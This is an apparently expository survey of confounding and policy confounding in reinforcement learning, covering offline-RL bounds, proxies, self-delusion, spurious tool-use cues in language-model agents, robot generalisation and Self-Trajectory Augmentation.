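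Standard offline methods assume no unmeasured confounding, which means that, given the recorded state, no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and what followed. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example that violates this assumption. Experienced doctors may choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. Such patients do badly under any treatment, so the records can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

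### A coin that only the demonstrator sees

Hidden information can also make an action look too good. In each round of a game, someone tosses a fair coin, U, and the player can bet on heads, bet on tails or play safe. A bet pays 1 if it matches the coin and 0 otherwise, while playing safe always pays 0.7. The demonstrator sees the coin, but the log contains only actions and payments. The demonstrator plays safe 20 per cent of the time, whatever the coin shows, and bets in the other rounds, choosing the correct side with probability 0.9.

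The demonstrator therefore bets on heads in 72 per cent of rounds when the coin shows heads and in 8 per cent when it shows tails. Among the logged bets on heads, the share that won is

(0.5 × 0.72) / (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 0.9

The same holds for tails. A learner that estimates values directly from the log will value either bet at 0.9 and reject the safe action. But it doesn't observe the coin, so its own bets win only half the time. It averages 0.5 per round, when the safe action would have given it 0.7.

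Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the difference as two averages over the hidden variable. For a single state, they come to

average reward in the log = Σ reward(a,u) × P(u|a)

average reward when the learner acts = Σ reward(a,u) × P(u)

The log weights each side of the coin by how often it appeared with the bet. The learner chooses its bet independently of the coin, so each side should have a weight of one half.

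More rounds from the same demonstrator would only bring the estimate closer to 0.9. No analysis of the actions and payments alone can correct the estimate either, because a different game would produce the same log. In that game, the demonstrator knows nothing and picks bets at random, and every bet wins with probability 0.9 regardless of who makes it. Betting is the best choice in that game, whereas playing safe is best in the original. In causal inference, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine its value, so the value of a bet is not identifiable here. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) make the general point in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that more data, memory and computing power will not solve every decision problem.

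In the T-Maze, by contrast, the agent still received the signal, so it could learn from more varied runs to use the signal again. Different logs could help in the coin game too. If the demonstrator sometimes bet without looking and the log marked those rounds, the average over those rounds would be 0.5.

### Assuming the worst about untried actions

When the data cannot determine a policy's value, they may still limit it. The demonstrator bet on heads in 40 per cent of rounds and won 0.9 on average in those rounds. The average that bets on heads would have won in the other 60 per cent is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The value of always betting on heads is therefore at least 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.36 and at most 0.36 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96. The true value, 0.5, lies inside this range.

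The same calculation for the safe action gives a range from 0.14 to 0.94. A learner that picks the action with the highest lower bound would still bet, mainly because the demonstrator bet more often. It would choose correctly if it also knew that the safe action always pays 0.7. The lower bound guarantees a minimum return, but the action with the highest lower bound may not be the best one.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends this bound to tasks with many steps. Let r̄ be the average logged reward for action a in state s, and let L be the lower bound on its value. Then

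L(s,a) = P(a|s) × (r̄ + γ × average of max L(s′,·)) + (1 − P(a|s)) × (lowest reward + γ × worst max L(s′,·))

Here P(a|s) is how often the demonstrator took action a in state s. The first part is the usual DQN target, averaged over the logged next states. The second part assumes that, whenever the demonstrator did something else, action a would have brought the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible state. The resulting algorithm, Causal DQN, applies the usual target to the logged action and this worst-case target to every other action.

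The researchers tested it on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator, a trained agent with a memory, saw the whole screen. Two ordinary DQNs, one with a memory, learned from the demonstrator's play with part of the screen masked. A third DQN played the masked games itself. In Pong, the mask hid the score and the opponent's side. Shots to the centre were misleading because the demonstrator tended to play them only when the opponent was stuck in a corner.

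Each program trained for a million steps, and the researchers averaged scores over five random seeds. The last row of the table averages the scores across all 12 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own masked play | DQN, demonstrator's play | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
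| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 237.2 | 281.6 | 980.0 |
| Normalised mean | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. In Pong, it learned to place the ball in the corners, where the built-in opponent could not return it.

These gains are large, but they do not show how much harm the hidden information did. The DQN that played the masked games itself had no confounded data and failed almost as badly. It usually began to improve only after about three million steps. Ostrovski and colleagues showed that ordinary DQNs also tend to fail when they learn passively from another agent's play, even if nothing is hidden. Causal DQN lowers the value of actions the demonstrator rarely took, which should also help with passive learning. A useful control would be to give the learners the full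 screen and the same demonstrations, or to compare Causal DQN with another pessimistic method.

The hidden information is also less essential in the games than in the coin game. The researchers chose what to mask partly from saliency maps, and they argue that a Pong player can win without seeing the opponent or the score. In the coin game, no strategy can make up for not seeing the coin.

### Limiting how much the hidden cause can matter

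Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, but an analyst can narrow them by assuming a limit on the hidden cause's influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method in which the hidden cause can change the odds of an action by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

The survey covers applications to sepsis treatment and to a trial with autistic children. When only one chosen decision could be confounded, the method could distinguish policies even at Γ above 5. When every decision could be confounded, the ranges became uninformative at a Γ of around 1.5, because they widen exponentially with the number of decisions. In the coin game, seeing heads instead of tails raises the odds of a bet on heads from 0.08/0.92 to 0.72/0.28, or about thirtyfold. Assuming Γ = 5 would be badly wrong in that game, and no one could detect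 the error from the log.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an evaluation if its range is narrow and collecting data that resolve the confounding if the range is wide. This advice is sound only if the assumed limit on the confounding is correct.

### Adjusting for a cause that nobody recorded

If the log included the coin, the learner could adjust for it as in the barometer example, weighting each side by one half. Some methods are said to make this adjustment without a record of the hidden cause, so it's worth checking what they calculate.

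Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a version of the SAC algorithm called DoSAC. They treat the previous state and action as the variables to adjust for. Their formula averages the policy over pasts drawn from the overall distribution of pasts, whatever the current state is:

π(a|do(s)) = Σ p(a|s,past) × p(past)

Their program instead guesses the past from the current state, which replaces p(past) with p(past|s). By the ordinary rules of probability,

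Σ p(a|s,past) × p(past|s) = p(a|s)

This is the unadjusted policy that the method was meant to replace. The program draws a past at random and then an action, but both draws depend only on the current state, so the calculation leaves out the hidden cause.

Vo and colleagues' experiments also test little confounding. The researchers add random noise to the agent's chosen action, drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the state. This makes control harder, but it does not simulate a demonstrator who acts on hidden information. DoSAC's reported advantage over SAC therefore needs another explanation, such as its different network or extra randomness.

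In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues use a learned causal graph as a stand-in for hidden confounders in robot tasks. They prove that the graph is uniquely identifiable, but the theorem assumes that all the state variables and the action are observable. The graph shows which observed variables influence which others. This may help the robot ignore irrelevant objects, but the adjustment requires the value of the unrecorded variable, which the graph does not provide.

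Not every method described as "causal" handles hidden confounders. *Turning Sand to Gold* (Fiskus and Shaham, 2025) derives a "causal bound" that helps agents learn from old data, but it explicitly assumes there are no hidden confounders.

Knowledge of how the environment works can make up for missing records. A learner that knows the rules of the coin game can work out the coin from every logged bet, since a winning bet matched it and a losing bet did not. This reveals heads in 40 per cent of all rounds and tails in another 40 per cent. Even if the coin landed the same way in every safe round, that side would have come up in at most 60 per cent of all rounds. A bet on either side is therefore worth at most 0.6, so the safe option, worth 0.7, is better. The log alone is also consistent with a game in which every bet wins 90 per cent of the time, but the rules exclude that game.

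### Proxies and instruments

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries some information about the hidden cause. Suppose the log includes a blurry photograph of the coin, which a program reads correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the bet and the payment. If the true share of heads in some set of rounds is q, the program will read heads in a share

r = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

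Solving for q gives (r − 0.2)/0.6. The learner never finds out what the coin showed in any particular round, but it can apply this formula separately to winning and losing bets on heads to calculate that all the winning rounds were heads and all the losing rounds were tails. It can also calculate that heads came up in half of all rounds, which gives the correct value of 0.5 for the bet.

The division by 0.6 would become a division by 0.02 if the program read the photograph correctly only 51 per cent of the time, and a small sampling error in r would become fifty times as large. At 50 per cent, the photograph would be useless. The learner also has to know the program's error rate or work it out from a second proxy.

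*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses the previous and current observations as two proxies for a hidden state. Its formulas invert matrices of probabilities, so they work only if the observations distinguish the hidden states well enough for the inverses to exist.

An instrument is a variable that affects the action but has no other connection to the outcome, such as a random instruction that some demonstrators follow. Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies from several datasets when no single dataset is enough. For simple one-step problems with linear models, they prove that the loss from imperfect estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. This is consistent with the coin example because the data now include variables that carry the missing information. The guarantee depends on knowing the causal structure and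 on a "completeness" condition, which plays the same role as the matrix inverses.

Giving a policy a proxy as an input can also improve its decisions just by giving it more information. In simulated dosage, pricing and targeting tasks, da Costa Cunha and colleagues report 65 per cent more reward from a method that does this. The gain does not mean the method recovered the hidden cause.

### When the mix of hidden contexts changes

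The most direct solution is often for the learner to try the actions itself. After 100 bets, it would usually have a win rate between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to prefer a safe option worth 0.7. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss methods for learning as much as possible from logs before experimenting.

An imitator that receives no reward does not benefit from interaction in the same way. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak et al., 2021) studies a learner that can see the relevant context when it acts, although the expert's logs omit it. The mix of contexts may also differ between the logs and the learner's environment.

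In a variant of the coin game, the learner now sees the coin, but the log contains only the expert's bets, 60 per cent of which were on heads. The coin may have shown heads 60 per cent of the time and the expert matched it. Or it may have shown heads 40 per cent of the time, the game rewarded mismatches, and the expert always bet on the opposite side. Both explanations produce the same log, and an imitator that adopts the wrong one loses every round.

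Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such catastrophic mistakes are possible whenever the context does not affect how states change and there are at least as many contexts as actions. If the context affects how states change but not the reward, the learner can imitate the expert by reproducing its overall mix of states and actions, provided that every context the learner will meet also occurred in the expert's data.

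In a simulated recommendation system, imitators learned from 100 expert trajectories with the user's characteristics removed. They performed optimally when the mix of users stayed the same, worse as it shifted, and catastrophically when the distribution was fully reversed. They still scored well on their training objective.

If the learner also receives rewards, it can safely use the logs as a supplement. Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight whole expert trajectories to resemble the learner's current mix of states and actions, then give the learner a bonus for behaving like the expert. They prove that this converges to an optimal policy, but not that the expert data make learning faster. Expert data improved results in four simulated care tasks, such as feeding and dressing a patient. In several tasks, the reweighting helped further when the mix of patients had changed.

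### When only the reason for a correlation is hidden

Sometimes the learner observes every variable it needs, and only the reason two of them occur together is hidden. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi et al., 2023) gives the example of a car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity, which the car does not observe, causes this pattern. The car does observe both brightness and traffic, so it could learn to respond to traffic alone.

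Their method breaks the correlation by editing the training data. It replaces one variable in a recorded state with its value from another state that differs greatly in that variable but little in the others. A learned model then predicts the reward and next state, and SAC trains on a mixture of real and edited data.

They tested the new method on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks in which the usual correlation changed. Scores were scaled so that ordinary SAC scored 1 before the change. After the change, ordinary SAC scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and the new method scored between 0.61 and 1.04. Methods that only added random noise to states sometimes did worse than ordinary SAC.

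The method works without estimating the hidden cause. In this respect, the problem is more like policy confounding than like the coin game, where the log contains no coin values to swap. Ding and colleagues warn that swaps can also break real causal links. When they edited more than 80 per cent of the training data, performance fell both before and after the change. They tested the method only on states with few variables, not on images.

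### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

An imitator may be able to use earlier steps to infer what the demonstrator knew. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden causes that the demonstrator could see from those that nobody saw. The demonstrator's past actions reveal something about the causes it could see, so a policy that uses the history can imitate it more accurately. If the same coin stayed on the table for ten rounds, the demonstrator's first few bets would show which side was up.

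This inference fails if the imitator made the earlier bets itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting error self-delusion. In their example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's behaviour correctly predicts a prize in whichever box the expert opens. When the model must choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

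Ortega and colleagues say this is unrelated to confounding in observational data, although the calculation for a single step is the same as in the coin game. Over many steps, the model's mistaken evidence can accumulate. They demonstrate this with five slot machines. One pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

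If the model treats its own choices as the expert's, each time it chooses a machine it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out should divide those odds by 3. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in a machine that has just failed. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs shown. When the calculation treated the model's choices as interventions and updated only on the payouts, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine.

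The same can happen when a language model continues its own text. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu. If a model trained only to predict text produces that sentence by chance, it may treat it as equally good evidence about the menu and repeat the claim. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

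Their remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert say what the right action would have been at each step. This resembles DAgger, but here the expert's answers are necessary even with unlimited data and a perfect network. A fixed dataset cannot supply them, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the model's action differs from the recorded one. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the prize was in the other box.

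Language models can also learn from a teacher that has information they lack. In self-distillation, a copy of the model receives extra material, such as a worked solution, and the original learns to imitate the copy's answers without seeing that material. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes an experiment in which self-distillation lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17 per cent in relative terms. The review attributes the drop to the kind of information the teacher received, not to self-distillation itself.

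## Language-model agents and robots trained by reinforcement learning

Developers usually train language-model agents in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally attempts tasks itself and learns from the rewards (reinforcement learning). Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, go through similar stages, with recorded demonstrations in place of example answers. The data used in each stage can introduce misleading correlations.

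| Source of data | Who shapes it | Misleading correlation that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded text and demonstrations | Writers and demonstrators | Something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions, or depends on information missing from the record |
| Prompts and starting situations | Developers | A superficial feature that appears with only one kind of task |
| The model's own attempts | The current policy | A pattern created by the policy's own routine (policy confounding) |

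A habit that appears during reinforcement learning may have formed earlier. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) starts from the idea that a language model may contain several policies for different conditions, and that reinforcement learning may change which one the model uses without changing the policies themselves.

### A label that triggers web searches

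In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. In each training run, they added one cue to every factual question and left the mathematics problems unchanged. The cue was a label resembling an entry in a web index, a "reference" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these affects whether a question requires a search.

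They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that makes several attempts at each prompt, in this case eight. An attempt with reward R has the advantage

(R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Searching helps with factual questions, so training made searches more likely on those prompts. Because all of these prompts contained the cue, the updates could link searching to the cue as well as to the question. No mathematics problem contained the cue, so training did not correct this link.

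Yang and colleagues broke the correlation by giving the agent the same mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched, as a percentage, when the cue was the web-index label. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of simpler problems.

| Training | DeepMath, cue | DeepMath, no cue | GSM8K, cue | GSM8K, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
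| No reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Without cues | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| With the cue | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| With the cue and the tool-necessity reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The other two cues also led to unnecessary searches. After training with the answer-tag instruction, for example, the cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 percentage points. This habit can be hard to detect from final answers alone, since on GSM8K the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but reduced accuracy only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent.

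Yang and colleagues also added programming cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems, but these had no comparable effect. They attribute this to competence, since over 30 training steps accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as programming cues attached to factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The model presumably learned what such cues mean by imitating recorded text, and that association may have made the shortcut easier to learn. The evidence for the competence explanation is only suggestive, because each run used one random seed and the model learned only one tool well.

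Weaker correlations did less harm. When 80 per cent of the training prompts with the answer-tag cue were factual questions, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70 per cent, it had no effect.

The tool-necessity reward deducts 0.5 for each tool call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, judges unnecessary. It almost eliminated searches on mathematics problems, and accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index label rose from 83.0 to 92.8 per cent. But the agent never saw a mathematics problem with the cue in training, so the penalty may have worked by making it less likely to search on any task. Yang and colleagues do not rule this out, because they report results with this reward only for mathematics, where searching is never needed.

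### The correlation came from the prompts

In the tool-use experiment, the cue and the search have a common cause:

cue ← type of question → search

The researchers created the left-hand arrow when they wrote the prompts. The right-hand arrow comes from the agent's policy, which may be why the shortcut formed only for a tool the agent had learned to use. No policy could have put the cue on a mathematics problem, though a different one could have searched less. A mathematics problem with the cue is therefore an unreachable state, and the experiment does not test policy confounding or out-of-trajectory generalisation. It is closer to the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where the levels fixed the coin's position.

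### Robots that practise beyond their demonstrations

In robotics, an agent's own attempts can provide more varied experience than demonstrations. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to train OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, to put an object on a plate in simulation. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, about the number after which more stopped helping. The other imitated 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

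| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| New positions for object and plate | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| New starting pose for the robot | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

Some of the gap arises because reinforcement learning also performed better under training conditions. Relative to each method's success under those conditions, a new robot pose reduced success by 57 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and by 15 per cent after reinforcement learning. With an unfamiliar table, the two methods had similar relative losses of 8 and 10 per cent respectively.

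The new starting poses come closest to testing out-of-trajectory generalisation, because a different policy could have moved the arm into many of them during training. Unfamiliar tables and objects, by contrast, change the environment.

The planner's demonstrations followed a narrow set of paths and apparently contained no recoveries from mistakes. When the object moved, the robot trained to imitate them kept moving towards the wrong place. The robot trained by reinforcement learning covered more of the workspace, turned its gripper through a wider range of angles, and learned from its own mistakes how to recover from failed grasps.

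Randomly placed objects also kept the reinforcement-learning agent's training varied, whereas a T-Maze agent starts every run in the same cell. Liu and colleagues did not separate the benefit of broader data from the benefit of learning from rewards. They could do so by training another model to imitate the reinforcement-learning agent's successful attempts.

### When the usual route is blocked

Reinforcement learning can instead narrow a policy that already knows several ways to do a task. In WallDetour, a task from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, two routes lead to the same target. The left one is shorter. The reward is

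0.9 × success + 0.1 × path efficiency

Ma and colleagues trained two policies from the same model, which had learned both routes through supervised fine-tuning. After training to maximise reward, 95 per cent of successful runs went left and 5 per cent right. After trajectory matching, the alternative they propose, the split was 55 to 45. When they blocked the left route, the reward-maximising policy failed, but the trajectory-matching policy reached the target by going right.

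Trajectory matching compares several runs from the same starting state. It rescales their rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then gives each run i a target probability of

exp(β × rescaled reward of i) / sum of the same term over all runs in the group

Here β controls how strongly the method favours higher rewards. Training moves the policy's relative probabilities for the runs towards these targets. If a run on the longer route is less likely than its target, training makes it more likely, even though a better run exists. Reward maximisation has no such target, so it keeps pushing the policy towards the left route even if that route has only a slight advantage.

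The rescaling affects how well this works. Suppose four of eight runs go left and earn 1, two go right and earn 0.97, and two fail and earn 0. With β = 1, a run on the right has a target about 93 per cent as high as one on the left. If instead all eight runs succeed, four on each route, the rescaling magnifies the same 0.03 gap in reward, and the target on the right falls to about 14 per cent of the target on the left.

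Path efficiency contributes at most 0.1 to the reward, so the more even split reduces the reward by at most 0.04 per successful run, which is a small loss if the left route might close.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot that could place a red block on either of two targets. The reward-maximising policy chose the closer target in both runs shown and failed when that target was blocked, while the trajectory-matching policy used the other one. Ma and colleagues give no success rates or numbers of attempts for either blocked test. Without those numbers, the reported failure of the WallDetour policy is hard to interpret, because a policy that still goes right 5 per cent of the time should occasionally succeed.

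The experiments show reinforcement learning concentrating on one path, which is a precondition for policy confounding. But neither test shows that the policy ignored information it needed. These policies failed to switch to the alternative, whereas the office robot took the detour and then fetched the wrong thing.

### How far the gridworld theory applies

When a language model writes text, its state consists of the prompt and every token (a word or part of a word) written so far. Cai, Wu and colleagues point out in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) that each token extends this state, so only one sequence of tokens can lead to any given state. Information in the prompt therefore remains available, as the signal did in the T-Maze agent's memory, unless a program shortens the history. The model may still learn to ignore the information.

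Small changes in a policy can also make previously common states rare, because probabilities multiply along a trajectory. If an update makes each token in an answer 1 per cent less likely, the probability of reaching the state after 500 tokens falls to less than 1 per cent of its earlier value (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). A routine that formed during reinforcement learning could therefore leave most alternative histories out of the training data.

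Unlike maze agents, language models first learn from a vast range of text, and developers usually train them on many different prompts. This should make narrow experience less damaging, but it does not always protect existing skills. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning in one environment raised average scores in others by about 3 points. Yet when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the grid-world game BabyAI, its score on the shopping task WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Because WebShop is a different environment, this drop does not show how the agent would handle a detour in BabyAI.

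GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, the step that Suau suspects of harming PPO. But if every attempt at a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward stops reinforcing the routine, though other parts of the training objective can still change the model. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning varies between attempts but hardly depends on the input. They found that when rewards differ little between attempts, the updates come mostly from terms that keep the policy varied and close to the original model, whatever the input. Training on prompts with more varied rewards made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance. An agent can therefore come to ignore its input even if its behaviour has not created a spurious correlation.

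### Starting from another model's work

In several studies from 2026, an agent takes over another model's unfinished work, but none of these studies isolates policy confounding. The largest, *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), used 500 real software problems and switched models partway through. The new model received either the full history or only the edited files. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points.

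| Model that takes over | Working alone | Full history | Edited files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, from Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from Luna | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, from Opus 4.7 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from Sol | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

Stronger models did worse when given a weaker model's history, and weaker models did better when given a stronger model's history. An unfamiliar history is therefore not harmful in itself. Ganz and colleagues did not compare these histories with equally good or bad ones from the model's own runs, so they cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of quality.

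Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, partly controlled for quality by comparing runs with the same earlier successes and failures. The effect was smaller but in the same direction. Models also adopted habits from the history. On shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned checking its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned checking about as rarely as the smaller model did. These habits came from text in the model's context, without further training, so they resemble imitation more than a habit learned through reward. Choi and colleagues add that the changes in behaviour do not establish why performance changed.

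Two other handover studies address different questions. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measures what is lost when each agent in a chain receives only a 300-character note from the one before it. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that switching models for only the last turn of a conversation can improve or worsen the results.

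*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025), an earlier study, offers evidence about the effect of training. Li and Goyal interrupted models with part of their own reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models had reliably solved, the models still reached the right answer 74.9 per cent of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics without interruptions, did so only 33.4 per cent of the time, compared with 98.4 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

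Reinforcement learning often helped models recover. R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered 60.6 per cent of the time, and two versions that other developers had further trained with reinforcement learning recovered 82.4 and 88.0 per cent. AM-Thinking-32B was also trained with reinforcement learning, so this training does not guarantee recovery. Li and Goyal did not test whether a model's own routine had made some part of the prompt look redundant.

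A researcher could test for policy confounding with a customer-service agent that always opens the current customer's record before replying. During reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to act on whichever record is open and ignore the customer's name. The researcher could then give the agent a conversation in which someone else's record is open, a state that another policy could have reached in training. If the agent handled this correctly before reinforcement learning but not afterwards, and changing the name no longer affected its reply, policy confounding would be the likely explanation. The researcher could also train a second agent with the wrong customer's record occasionally open, to test whether more varied experience prevents the failure.

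## Training on a wider range of states

The office robot has never been in the printer room on a coffee errand, so it has no data to learn from about what to do there. The obvious remedy is to give it that experience during training. Suau and colleagues recommend training on a wider range of trajectories to weaken the correlations that a settled policy creates, though they admit this is not a complete solution. Another approach leaves the data unchanged and restricts which information the network can use or drop.

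### Adding the missing combination

Once its policy has settled, the T-Maze agent lacks experience of being in the upper row after a purple signal or in the lower row after a green one. Several kinds of variety in training can provide this experience, but each can also fail to do so.

| Source of variety | How it breaks the link in the T-Maze | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Varied starts | Some runs begin in the upper row with a purple signal in memory | Runs that begin further along the usual routes still pair each row with its own signal |
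| Exploration | Random moves take the agent into the other row | In Key2Door, the agent would have to make several wrong moves in a row |
| Randomised dynamics | The maze sometimes moves the agent to the other row | Random delays, such as those from sticky actions, may change only when the agent arrives |
| Older policies' data | Early runs include wandering after both signals | A small buffer soon discards them |

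Even a modest amount of the right data makes a difference. Suppose a share m of the arrivals at the green goal come from runs in which location and signal are unrelated. The signal was then purple on m/2 of all arrivals. A network that predicts the reward from location alone has a mean squared error of

4 × (m/2) × (1 − m/2)

This is about 0.04 for m = 0.02 and 0.36 for m = 0.2. Using the signal would remove the error, so it would help the network about nine times as much when m = 0.2.

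More varied training helps only if it changes one of the correlated variables without changing the other. Repainting the office or making the floor slippery would greatly vary the robot's experience, but the robot would still enter the printer room only for copies. The advantage baseline that Suau studied also cannot supply experiences that never occurred.

Suau and colleagues suggest research into which experiences an off-policy learner should keep in its replay buffer. One simple rule would be to keep a random sample of all experiences so far, instead of the usual most recent ones. After 100,000 steps, of which the first 20,000 were exploration, a buffer of 10,000 experiences would still hold about 2,000 from the exploration phase, compared with none under the usual rule.

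### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

Lan and colleagues used varied starting states to make simulated robots fall less often after handovers. They first trained several other agents, then started some of a new SAC agent's training runs partway through those agents' good trajectories. From there, the new agent experienced the results of its own attempts to recover. The researchers chose this over adding the other agents' data to its replay buffer because most algorithms learn poorly from actions they would not take themselves.

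Starting training episodes from states that other agents had reached helped only when there were enough of those agents. On Humanoid, using one other agent raised the failure rate after handovers between SAC agents from 38.0 to 55.7 per cent, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to the other agent's trajectories. The rate fell to 24.0 per cent with four other agents and 11.4 per cent with eight, but sixteen brought no further improvement. Each agent trained for three million steps, so training with sixteen other agents took 51 million steps in total, including the new agent's own.

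Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA) avoids this expense by using the agent's own past. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so it may no longer be familiar with states from its earlier runs. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program decides at random whether to start a run in the usual way or from a stored state. A run from the usual start can last 1,000 steps.
2. To choose a stored state, it draws a few candidates at random, five in the main experiment. It restarts the robot from the one with the lowest Q-value for the action the agent would take there.
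3. The agent continues from that state for only a short time. Agents usually fail soon after taking over, so a long run would add little.
4. The new experience goes into the replay buffer, and SAC trains on it as usual.
5. The program scores each state in the run by adding up the next 50 rewards. It stores the states whose scores are among the highest in the latest round.

The score covers only 50 steps because an exploratory action may ruin a run that began well, and the early states of that run are still worth keeping. As the agent improves, the program also stops using stored states whose scores have become low by its current standard.

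Together, the scoring and selection rules make the program favour states that the agent once handled well but now gives low Q-values. Low Q-values alone would often lead it to choose states in which the robot was already falling. The scoring rule excludes most of these, because the program stores only states from which the agent has done well.

The table gives percentage failure rates on Humanoid, grouped by the algorithm that trained the agent in control before the handover. SA-PPO is the version of PPO trained with disturbed observations.

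| Handover from | SAC | SAC, starts from 16 other agents | SAC with STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0 | 13.2 | 5.77 |
| TD3 | 33.6 | 7.81 | 3.76 |
| PPO | 48.8 | 25.0 | 9.95 |
| SA-PPO | 83.8 | 58.1 | 25.2 |

STA achieved this with the same three million steps as ordinary SAC, and its average return from the usual start was no lower (5,899 against 5,650). Each agent still ran in only one posture, but could now move the robot into it from another agent's posture without falling.

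Much of the gain came from choosing difficult states. When the program instead picked stored states at random, the agent failed 19.7 per cent of handovers from SAC agents and 64.2 per cent of those from SA-PPO agents. On Hopper, STA reduced failures after SAC handovers from 32.6 to 9.80 per cent, but starting from states reached by sixteen other agents reduced them to 2.59 per cent. Lan and colleagues point out that Q-values on Hopper differ little between familiar and unfamiliar states, which makes them a poor basis for choosing training states.

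The same weakness could make STA a poor remedy for policy confounding. A T-Maze agent that relies on location would give the upper row a high value even after a purple signal, because it does not distinguish this state from its usual one. STA picks the states with the lowest values, so it would skip the state the agent needs to practise. STA suits agents that undervalue unfamiliar states, as SAC did on Humanoid. Its success there is consistent with those agents failing because the states were unfamiliar, but it is little evidence of whether they ignored a variable.

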